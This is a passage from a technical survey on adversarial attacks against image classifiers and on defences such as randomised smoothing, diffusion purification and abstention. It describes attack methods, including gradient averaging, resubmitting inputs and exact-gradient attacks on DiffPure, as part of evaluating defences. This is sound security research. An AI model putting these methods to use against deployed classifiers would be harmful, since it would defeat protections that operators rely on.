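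Instead of choosing between networks, a defender can add random noise to the image and run one network. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved how far an attacker can raise the error of such a classifier. If the noise on each pixel value is normal with standard deviation σ, and the attacker may move the image by an overall distance d, then

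error under attack ≤ ordinary error + 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The reason is that the noisy versions of two nearby images overlap. The network often receives inputs that could have come from either image, so the probabilities of its answers cannot differ much. The bound holds for any network and any number of classes.

When σ and d are both 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can add at most 38 percentage points to the error. This guarantee weakens as the changes get larger. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an overall distance of 1.74, at which the bound allows an extra 92 points. More noise tightens the bound but obscures the image, and with enough noise the classifier guesses at random, so its error is the same with or without an attacker. Pinot and colleagues report CIFAR-10 models with over 82% accuracy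 on unaltered images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% for changes up to a distance of 0.5.

Randomised smoothing uses the same noise but adds a vote. The classifier makes many noisy copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the class that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning class cannot change for any image within a distance of

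R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the winner's probability on a noisy copy and p_B is the runner-up's. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. A simpler and slightly looser version, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) spells out, replaces p_B with 1 − p_A and gives R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a winner with 60% of the probability has a certified radius of 0.06, and one with 99% has a radius of 0.58.

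Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the classifier must estimate it. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure. The classifier first labels a small batch of noisy copies and takes the most common label as the likely winner. It then uses a larger, fresh batch to compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where the defender chooses α. If the lower bound is not above one half, the classifier cannot confirm that the label has a majority, so it abstains.

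The number of copies limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies in the larger batch agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.38 for 100 unanimous copies and 0.95 for 100,000, but the larger radius requires 100,000 runs of the network per query.

The error probability α applies to each query separately. At α = 0.001, an attacker who sends 1,000 inputs on which the vote is close has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. As with other certificates, the certified class may also be wrong. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a different formula for the radius, but still calculates it from sampled estimates of the winner's and runner-up's probabilities.

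### What voting does to each input

A vote makes the answer more reliable on some inputs and more reliably wrong on others. Suppose there are two classes and each noisy copy gives the right answer with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that the majority of 101 copies is wrong is the chance that at most 50 are right:

Σⱼ C(101, j) · c^j · (1 − c)^(101 − j), for j from 0 to 50

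| Chance that one copy is right | Error without a vote | Error with 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 2% |
| 55% | 45% | 16% |
| 51% | 49% | 42% |
| 49% | 51% | 58% |
| 45% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 60% | 98% |

Taking more votes moves each input's failure rate closer to 0% or 100%, except in an exact tie, where it stays at 50%. With more than two classes, the vote moves towards the most probable class, even if that class gets less than half of the votes.

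Voting helps when the attacker has to accept a random image and most images have c well above one half, because it removes errors on inputs where the most probable answer was right but r_x was still high. Under the test set attack, it does more harm than good, because it removes most of the protection that random answers offered against repetition. Without a vote, an attacker who finds an image with c = 40% gets wrong answers to 60% of queries. With 101 votes, this rises to 98%, almost as high as against a deterministic classifier.

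### Fixing the random draws in advance

A defender can also use the same random numbers for every query. The defender draws t sets of them before deployment and answers every query with the majority vote of the t resulting classifiers, which makes the combined classifier deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proved that this need not reduce robustness much.

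The theorem assumes two classes and a finite set A of changes open to the attacker. Take a small margin η, and call an input "safe" if the original classifier's error on it stays below 1/2 − η under every change in A. If

t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draws, the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the fixed vote is at most δ plus the share of unsafe inputs. The margin is necessary for the reason visible in the table: a vote helps only where each voter is right more than half the time. The logarithm appears because the same fixed draws have to work against every change at once.

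The share of unsafe inputs can be larger than the stochastic classifier's average error. If that error is 10% under attack, the theorem allows up to 25% of inputs to be unsafe at η = 0.1. Images also require a very large number of votes. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so A has up to 17^3072 members. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 87 million votes.

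Ahmadi and colleagues used far fewer in their experiment, which started from a CIFAR-10 defence by Dong and Xu that puts random filters in the network's first layer. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence. The fixed networks' vote was slightly more accurate, at 86.0% compared with 85.8% on unaltered images and 63.0% compared with 62.5% under a 20-step gradient attack.

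This suggests that fixed draws can replace fresh ones in practice, although the theorem doesn't cover training a separate network for each draw. The absolute accuracy figures are probably too high. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks that should be much stronger than a single gradient step, left the fixed vote with 67.0% accuracy, while a single-step attack left it with 66.0%. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack is not working properly against this defence.

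## How have randomised defences held up when tested?

Most randomised defences looked strong when their developers published them but much weaker once other researchers worked out how to attack them. Part of the decline came from better attacks, and the rest came from letting the attacker submit the same image more than once, which most early tests did not allow.

### Random changes to the input

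Early randomised defences altered each image at random before classifying it. One resized the image and padded its edges by random amounts, and came second in a NeurIPS 2017 competition. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) notes that the defence's developers had not tested it against an attacker who knew about the resizing.

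Random changes disrupt a gradient attack because a step that helps against one random draw may be useless against the next. The standard answer, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 as expectation over transformation, is the same averaging that attackers use against random mixtures of networks. With K draws of the random numbers, the attacker follows

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(tₖ(x)), y)

where tₖ(x) is the image after the kth random change. The method looks for a change that works against most draws, so it can fail if no such change exists or if the average is too noisy to follow.

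Raff and colleagues responded in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms, which picks image operations from a large pool and applies them in random order. They reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. Some operations, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained small networks to imitate them and used those networks' gradients instead.

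Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255. The attack with imitation networks left an accuracy of 52.32%, while using exact gradients wherever they existed left 25.24%. Even an attack that ignored the operations when calculating gradients did better than the imitation networks, leaving 36.49%. The imitations were poor partly because each of their output pixels could depend only on nearby input pixels, so they could not reproduce operations such as cropping, which moves pixels a long way.

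The same researchers then tried to build the strongest defence of this type, using only operations with exact gradients and tuning how often and how strongly each one applied. On Imagenette, the defence kept 70.79% accuracy under the usual averaged attack, but only 6.34% under a better attack with less noisy gradients. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 85.46% even with averaging, so high accuracy under AutoAttack is weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust. The better attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under the usual attack and 29.91% under the better one.

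Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that many such defences have too little randomness for an attacker to need to average over random draws. An ordinary gradient attack faces a new random change at every step, so a long attack already does some of this averaging. They also identified a trade-off. Developers often train the network on randomly changed images to keep it accurate on them, but the less these changes affect the network's answers, the less they disturb an adversarial example.

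### Sending the same input again

If a stochastic classifier answers an input correctly with probability p, and each query uses fresh random numbers, the probability that it answers correctly N times in a row is

p^N

An attacker can sometimes get past a randomised defence by submitting the same input repeatedly, without improving it between tries or knowing anything about the network. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

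Lucas and colleagues compare a stochastic classifier with a deterministic version that uses the same random numbers for every query. Let q be 1 if the deterministic version answers an input correctly and 0 if it does not. Their claim that p^N ≤ q for every input is false. If the fixed random numbers happen to produce a mistake, q is 0 while p^N is still above zero, so the stochastic classifier is safer on that input.

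The inequality does hold on average. The fixed random numbers are themselves one random draw, so over all inputs and all possible draws the average of q equals the average of p, and therefore

average of p^N ≤ average of p = average of q

Suppose p is 90% on each of 1,000 images. The deterministic version gets about 900 of them right, however often the attacker tries. If the attacker tries ten times on each image, the stochastic version gets only about 349 right every time. But those 349 include about 35 of the 100 images that the deterministic version always gets wrong.

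The average also holds only if nobody chose the images based on the fixed random numbers. An attacker who knows these numbers can search for images on which the defence fails when it uses them, which lowers q but not necessarily p. And the conclusion applies only to attackers who need a single success, not to those who benefit from every wrong answer.

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. They ran a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, without adversarial changes, and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. For every size, including the usual 100 copies, the version with fresh noise became less accurate than the version with fixed noise as the number of tries grew. Voting slows this decline but does not stop it. If a vote is right 98% of the time on an image, an attacker has an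 even chance of getting at least one wrong answer after about 34 tries.

### How diffusion purification works

Since 2022, most tests have been of defences that use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and many image generators use one to turn pure noise into a realistic picture. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean each image before an ordinary network classifies it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffPure the canonical defence of this type.

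DiffPure first adds noise to the image x:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ε is normally distributed noise and ᾱ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The idea is that the noise drowns the attacker's small change and the model removes both together. The defender does not have to retrain the classifier, and the method isn't tied to one kind of attack. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, describe the main trade-off: more noise drowns more of the attack but also destroys more of the picture. DiffPure adds 100 steps of noise, where generating a picture from scratch typically takes 1,000.

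Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that cleaning attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them further from the originals, with the overall distance rising from 1.08 to 3.64. When the noise was held fixed, however, cleaning pulled slightly different versions of an image closer together, and their typical distance from their centre fell from about 1.0 to 0.24. This makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes. Fresh noise spread repeated cleanings of a single image out to a distance of 3.28, so an attacker who does not know the noise has to find a change that works on widely scattered images.

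### From 71% to 46%

The first evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% against perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the whole cleaning process, but storing every intermediate result to compute it exactly takes more memory than researchers usually have. The evaluators therefore approximated the gradient with a method that needs little memory.

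In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using the exact gradient of a shorter version of its cleaning process with coarser steps. This reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 51.13%. Li and colleagues then calculated the gradient of the full process by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Their attack used 200 steps, averaging over 20 noise draws at each, and reduced accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the number of either draws or steps made no clear difference, so this attack had probably reached its limit.

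DiffPure's robustness score is 45.83%, lower than the 53.44% that adversarially trained models in Bunzel's compilation averaged under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues proposed training the diffusion model specifically to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. Their method was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure.

### Does the noise itself protect?

Lucas and colleagues also investigated what makes randomised defences robust. They attacked two versions of each of three defences, one that used fresh noise for every query and one that used the same noise every time. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. The two versions were also nearly equally robust for an energy-based defence, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more typical of the training data.

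DiffPure, by contrast, became less robust when its noise was fixed. It classified 67% of attacked images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Cycling through three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that 67% is about three quarters of 88%, and conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But fixing the noise raised the share of wrong answers from 12% to 33%, which contradicts their general claim that making a randomised defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness.

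The gap has two possible explanations. Fresh noise may protect the classifier, as in the coin-toss example, because a change that fools it under one noise pattern fails under another. Or the attack may have handled changing noise badly. The attack that gave 88% was probably weak, since later attacks left about half as much. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reran the approximate attack from DiffPure's first evaluation and also got 88%.

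Liu and Wei cite an evaluation in which DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the noise, compared with about 46% when the attacker knew only its distribution. Stronger attacks have not closed this gap. Liu and Wei attribute it to the attacker's gradients, which point in a poor direction when the noise is unknown, and found that averaging over draws of the noise does not fix this. A better attack might close some of the 29-point gap, but it may not close all of it, because having to choose the image before the defender draws the noise is a real disadvantage.

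The case against randomness is weaker for DiffPure than for smoothing. The argument about resubmission still holds, but DiffPure loses most of its robustness to a single submission if the defender fixes the noise and the attacker learns it.

### Ten submissions instead of one

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that robustness survives resubmission. It also changed the attack, because averaging can fail when noise draws have different weaknesses, just as it can against mixtures of networks. The new attack looks for the largest group of draws that one change can fool and concentrates on that group.

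One test of DiffPure used 512 CIFAR-10 images and cleaned each one ten times. The last column of the table shows what p^10 would be if every image had the average value of p.

| Largest change allowed | Right on one submission, on average | Right on all ten | Right on all ten if every image were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 76.6% | 38.9% |
| 4/255 | 66.6% | 35.2% | 1.7% |
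| 8/255 | 42.5% | 22.7% | 0.02% |

Even without an attack, DiffPure misclassified nearly a quarter of the images at least once in ten tries. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it classified unaltered images correctly 53% of the time and got only 27% of them right in all ten tries.

The last two columns differ so much because some images are harder than others. The defence classifies some correctly nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition changes little for either kind. Raising a defence's average accuracy to the power N can therefore make it look far worse than it is, so the calculation has to use a separate p for each image.

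In one sentence, *DiffHammer* gives DiffPure's robustness as 41.7% for one submission and 59.6% for ten. The labels are probably swapped, because extra submissions can't make a classifier more robust. Neither number matches the paper's tables, which are the safer source.

Wang, Fu and colleagues also proved that testing each image too few times makes a defence look better than it is. With one test per image, the estimated chance of surviving M submissions is p on average, when the true value is p^M. For p = 90% and M = 10, that means 90% instead of 35%. An unbiased estimate requires at least M tests. If n of N tests fail, it is

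C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

which is the chance that M tests picked at random from the N include none of the failures. One failure in 20 tests, for example, gives an estimated 50% chance of surviving ten submissions.

Purification can weaken a network that was already robust. An adversarially trained network scored 60.0% by itself. With DiffPure in front of it, it scored about 52% under the strongest attack, and about 35% when it had to classify an image correctly all ten times. The noise gave the attacker more chances to cause an error on images that the network alone would have classified correctly every time.

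### Correct gradients, votes and smoother changes

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient calculations of earlier evaluations, including the one in *DiffHammer*. In some cases, rounding made the attack and the defence run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps. Other implementations left out part of the gradient when the defence used the original image to guide the cleaning.

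They also argue that the diffusion model is a neural network that small input changes can steer, rather than a neutral filter between the attacker and the classifier. An attack with correct gradients makes the model produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

Against an attack with corrected gradients, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it cleaned each image once. When the attacker needed only one of ten cleanings to fail, accuracy was 17.19% under a standard attack and 10.16% under the method from *DiffHammer*. Kassis and colleagues then had the defender clean each image ten times and return the most common answer, which raised accuracy under the standard attack to only 39.45% and took ten times the computation. Attackers can still benefit from resubmitting an image, because each query uses ten new noise draws and a close vote can go their way on a later try.

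The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a later defence that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as a guide. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but the attack used to measure this omitted the gradient through the guidance, the only path through which the submitted image affects the answer. When the attack included this gradient, the defence classified 25.78% of images correctly by a vote over 128 cleaned versions of each image, and 2.73% when one wrong answer among the 128 counted as a failure.

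Voting failed almost completely when Kassis and colleagues used changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. The defender's noise masks these less well than the fine patterns that ordinary attacks create by altering each pixel separately. The researchers limited the perceived difference between images, as measured by a network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, rather than the change to each pixel. DiffPure's vote then got about 3% of CIFAR-10 images right and none of the ImageNet images.

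These results show that a vote which partly works against one set of changes can fail against another that people would also hardly notice. They are not comparable with the results at 8/255, because here the attacker can change individual pixels by more. They also don't show that diffusion purification is worse than the alternatives. When Kassis and colleagues put an adversarially trained network behind DiffPure, the smooth changes left only 0.78% accuracy.

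### Switching between purifiers

A defender could also choose at random between several cleaning methods. By the coin-toss argument, this helps only if a change that fools one method tends to fail against the others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that such changes usually fool the others too. They made adversarial images against one diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on other defences that used filtering, compression or diffusion. With changes of at most 4/255, the images fooled these defences 80.4% of the time on average.

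The attacker in this experiment had the exact classifier but did not know the purifier. A defender who also keeps the classifier secret might do better. Adversarial images made against weak purifiers also transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. But random switching is meant to work even against an attacker who knows everything except the random choice, and a set of similar purifiers probably adds little against such an attacker.

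Diffusion purifiers for text have not had comparable testing. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports that nobody has published an attack tailored to the two main ones, so their current scores are about as informative as DiffPure's were in 2022.

### When a test makes a defence look too weak

Nearly all the corrections so far lowered a defence's score, but Du and colleagues describe an error that makes a defence look weaker than it is. Some evaluations check the classifier's answer at every step of the attack and record a success at the first wrong answer, which may be a fluke if the classifier is stochastic. Suppose the classifier is wrong 2% of the time on an image and the attack makes no progress. Over 100 steps, the classifier still has an 87% chance of giving at least one wrong answer, and the image would then be counted as broken. If the attacker submitted that image once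 more, the classifier would get it right 98% of the time.

An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to a reported 46.88%. Du and colleagues retested DiffAttack's finished images with new noise. Accuracy was 55.49% with one cleaning per image and 61.57% when the classifier averaged its output over 50 cleanings. The original figure came from a different sample of images, which may explain some of the difference. Averaging also makes DiffPure a slower and steadier defence, so for a single submission it is fairer to compare 46.88% with 55.49%.

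DiffPure is not that robust, however. With exact gradients, Du and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 45.69% with one cleaning and 42.75% with 50. The original DiffAttack result was close to the truth because two errors roughly cancelled out. The attack was weak, which made DiffPure look stronger, but the test also counted flukes as successes, which made it look weaker. Earlier tests of an energy-based defence were much further off. They used approximate gradients and reported 54.90% accuracy, which exact gradients reduced to 6.08%.

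Testing each finished adversarial image only once gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of a defence's accuracy against a single submission. In three trials on the same 60 images, DiffPure's measured accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging over 50 cleanings narrowed the range to 55–58%.

Counting chance errors as successful attacks probably affects the lowest robustness figures for DiffPure too. Kassis and colleagues clean the image ten times at every attack step and stop once the attack succeeds, so over 100 steps the classifier has up to 1,000 chances to err. An image misclassified 0.2% of the time at every step would count as broken 86% of the time, but submitting it ten times would produce an error only 2% of the time. Their 17.19% therefore describes robustness against an attacker with many more than ten tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues report the lowest robustness found at any attack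 step, which also pushes the figure down. A cleaner test would finish the attack first and then submit the final image N times, with new noise each time.

The 22.7% of images that survived ten submissions in *DiffHammer* is higher than the 16.8% that survived when the attacker knew the noise. The two figures come from different experiments, so the difference may not be real, but they suggest that fresh noise loses its advantage after roughly ten submissions. A defender using DiffPure is probably better off with fresh noise against an attacker with fewer tries, but fixed noise is better against one who can try thousands of times and needs only one success, even if that attacker knows the noise.

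## What is gained by letting the classifier refuse to answer?

A classifier that may refuse to answer can withstand input changes about twice as large as those a classifier that must always pick a class can withstand, but it refuses many ordinary inputs. If the rule for refusing is fixed in advance, an attacker who finds one input that the classifier accepts and misclassifies can reuse it indefinitely. The strongest guarantees against such repeated attacks come from methods that analyse the incoming inputs before deciding which to refuse.

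### How to charge for refusals

A useful measure of an abstaining classifier has to count some refusals as errors. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) use two error measures. The natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or refuses, whereas the natural error rate r excludes refusals. The adversarial error is the share for which some permitted change makes the classifier give a wrong answer rather than refuse. A classifier that refuses everything has an adversarial error of zero and a natural error of 100%.

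Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, combines the two into a single "robust risk with detection":

average over (x, y) of [ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor a refusal ) ]

An input counts as a failure if the classifier does not answer the original correctly, or if any change within distance ε makes it give a wrong answer rather than refuse. Refusing an altered input does not count as a failure, however small the change.

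*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) penalises every refusal, including refusals of attacked inputs. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal, where c lies between 0 and 1/2. If c were zero, the classifier could refuse every input without penalty, and if it were above 1/2, guessing between two classes would incur a smaller penalty on average than refusing.

### When should a classifier refuse?

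The oldest rule, which Chow introduced for character recognition in 1957, is to refuse when confidence is low. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should refuse when

1 − p > c

If the penalty is 0.1 for refusing to answer and 1 for a wrong answer, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% sure. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that this rule is optimal when the developer knows the distribution of the inputs. Under attack, the classifier's confidence is unreliable because it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

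A second rule is to refuse any input that lies close to a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the answer. Most adversarial examples barely cross a boundary, so this rule catches many of them. Laidlaw and Feizi start from an adversarially trained network and refuse every input within distance γ of a boundary. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a large network, so the defender attacks each incoming image and refuses it if a change of at most γ alters the answer.

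The effect of γ depends on how far ordinary inputs lie from the boundary. Let F(t) be the share of ordinary inputs whose distance is below t, counting the distance as negative if the network gets the input wrong. Then

natural error = F(γ) and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

The second formula holds because an attacker can shift this distance by at most ε. To get a wrong answer accepted, they have to push the input at least γ past the boundary.

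A network can also learn which inputs to refuse. Laidlaw and Feizi's Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL) gives the network an extra output for refusals and trains it on adversarial examples. In one version, the loss on an adversarial example is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a is the probability of refusing. This loss is low if either probability is high. A weight on it controls how much accuracy on unperturbed inputs the network gives up.

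The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attacks of up to 8/255, with two of the eight CARL networks.

| Defence | Ordinary images: right | Refused | Wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Boundary rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Boundary rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, moderate weight on attacks | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
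| CARL, heavy weight on attacks | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

Reducing the adversarial error to between 10% and 15% means refusing nearly half of all ordinary images. CARL with a moderate weight does slightly better than the boundary rule at 4/255 on both scores, and is much faster because it does not have to attack every incoming image. But its adversarial error is probably an underestimate. Laidlaw and Feizi ran six attacks and counted an image as broken if any succeeded. For the moderate CARL network, the best single attack broke 22.3% of the images and all six together broke 28.2%. Since even the best attack missed so many images that others broke, a seventh would probably break more.

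*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that the trade-off between natural and adversarial error is unavoidable for two classes if the decision boundary stays fixed. When the refusal region grows, the classifier refuses some ordinary inputs it would have got right, which raises the natural error, and some attacked inputs it would have got wrong, which lowers the adversarial error. The extra natural error consists entirely of refusals, not wrong answers.

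The theorem compares two refusal regions on the same attacked inputs, but an attacker who knows about the larger region can avoid it, so the real gain may be smaller. CARL's improvement on both scores is consistent with the theorem, because CARL moves the boundary as well as the refusal region.

### A fixed rule only makes mistakes rarer

The success of the test set attack depends on r, the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier answers wrongly (the "Wrong" column of the table). Refusals do not count towards r. Allowing them lowers r from 22.9% to as little as 0.4%, even though Laidlaw and Feizi's natural error rises from 22.9% to 45.7%. At 0.4%, the attacker needs an average of 250 tries to find a first mistake, instead of about four, but can still repeat that mistake once it is found.

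At r = 0.4%, the exact formula for the error rate under repetition still gives 97.5% for an attacker with 10,000 queries. With 100 queries, the error rate is 18%, compared with 97% for the network that never refuses. A fixed refusal rule is therefore worth having if something else limits the number of queries and users can tolerate having 45% of ordinary images refused.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

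A detector, in this context, is a classifier that may refuse to answer. Tramèr proved that recognising a suspicious image and working out what it originally showed are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time is unlimited, even though the first seems easier.

The theorem says that a detector with robust risk β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

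1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the detector's answer to that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This works because every failure of the new classifier at ε/2 corresponds to a failure of the detector at ε. Suppose an attacker moves an original input x by at most ε/2 to x̂, and the new classifier gets x̂ wrong. If the detector itself gave that wrong answer, it fails on x. If the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong class, then x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, and the detector again fails on x. If the search found nothing, the detector must have refused x, since x was within the search radius, and refusing an unaltered input counts as a failure.

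Error-correcting codes use the same idea. They add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can notice or repair damage. If a code can detect up to 10 changed symbols, any two valid messages must differ in more than 10 places. A message with at most 5 changes is therefore closer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can repair it by picking the nearest valid one. Ordinary images correspond to valid messages, and the search for an accepted input corresponds to the repair.

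Tramèr also proved the converse, by building a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector refuses any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, the classifier must give the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of the altered input. That includes the midpoint between the two inputs, which is also within ε/2 of x. If the classifier is robust on x, its answer at the midpoint is right, so the accepted answer is right too. Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof works only if the midpoint exists, which is true for the usual distances between images but not for every measure.

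This detector is Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary rule with γ = ε/2, so their results can be used to measure the gain from the factor of two. Under attack at ε = 8/255, their network classifies 49.1% of images correctly without refusals. With refusals at γ = 4/255, it scores about 62.9% on Tramèr's measure, which is also its accuracy on ordinary images. Refusing therefore raises the score under attack by about 14 percentage points but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about the same amount.

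### What published detectors implied

Researchers had reason to distrust detectors well before this theorem. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection schemes from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than reported even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

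Grosse and colleagues added a class for adversarial examples and trained the network to use it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the new network caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made against the original one. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the new network directly, treating the extra class as one more answer to avoid. They succeeded every time, and the average change needed to fool the network grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence, the network caught 70% of attacks only if it also refused 40% of ordinary images.

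Tramèr's theorem can help spot such failures without a new attack. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either the detector is a breakthrough or its test was too weak. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the share of ordinary inputs refused, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary classification error. This sum is an upper limit on the robust risk, so the detector's implied robustness is at least as high as the sum suggests.

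The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Miller and colleagues reported results for their CIFAR-10 detector equivalent to 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to an overall distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. One MNIST detector reportedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace one digit with another.

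Some of the 12 implied only slightly higher robust accuracy than the best classifier had. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 43% against the classifier's 36%, and an ImageNet detector implied 7% against 5%. Better classifiers could close such small gaps, but the larger ones have lasted longer. Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector implied 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 10/255, while the best model in Bunzel's 2026 compilation reaches only 75.28% at the easier limit of 8/255.

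The results were implausible mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. Certified defences, whose robustness figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

### Could a detector be fast where a classifier is slow?

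The classifier in Tramèr's construction may have to search a whole region of possible images for one that the detector accepts. For a neural network, no known method does this reliably in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task on which every robust classifier is slow. A developer could use an approximate search, but attackers would look for images on which it fails.

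Tramèr doubts that computing time is the main obstacle to robustness. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on but do much worse on new ones, which points to a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved, for an artificial problem, that greater robustness requires more data regardless of the computing power available. The new classifier in Tramèr's theorem needs no more training data than the detector, so a very robust detector would mean that somebody had found a way to get a robust classifier from the same limited data.

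The theorem only converts a detector into a slow classifier, so it leaves open whether a robust detector can be easy to learn when a robust classifier is not. Other researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial problems on which a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn. The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not have this property.

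### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can move an input any distance, but only in random directions. Letting the classifier refuse helps much more against this attacker than against Tramèr's, who can choose any direction but can move the input only up to a fixed distance.

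The attack takes place in feature space, where an input's features are the numbers a network computes in its next-to-last layer. A tiny change to an image can move these features a long way. In the simplest version of the model, the attacker may move the features to any point on a random line through them. The true class stays the same.

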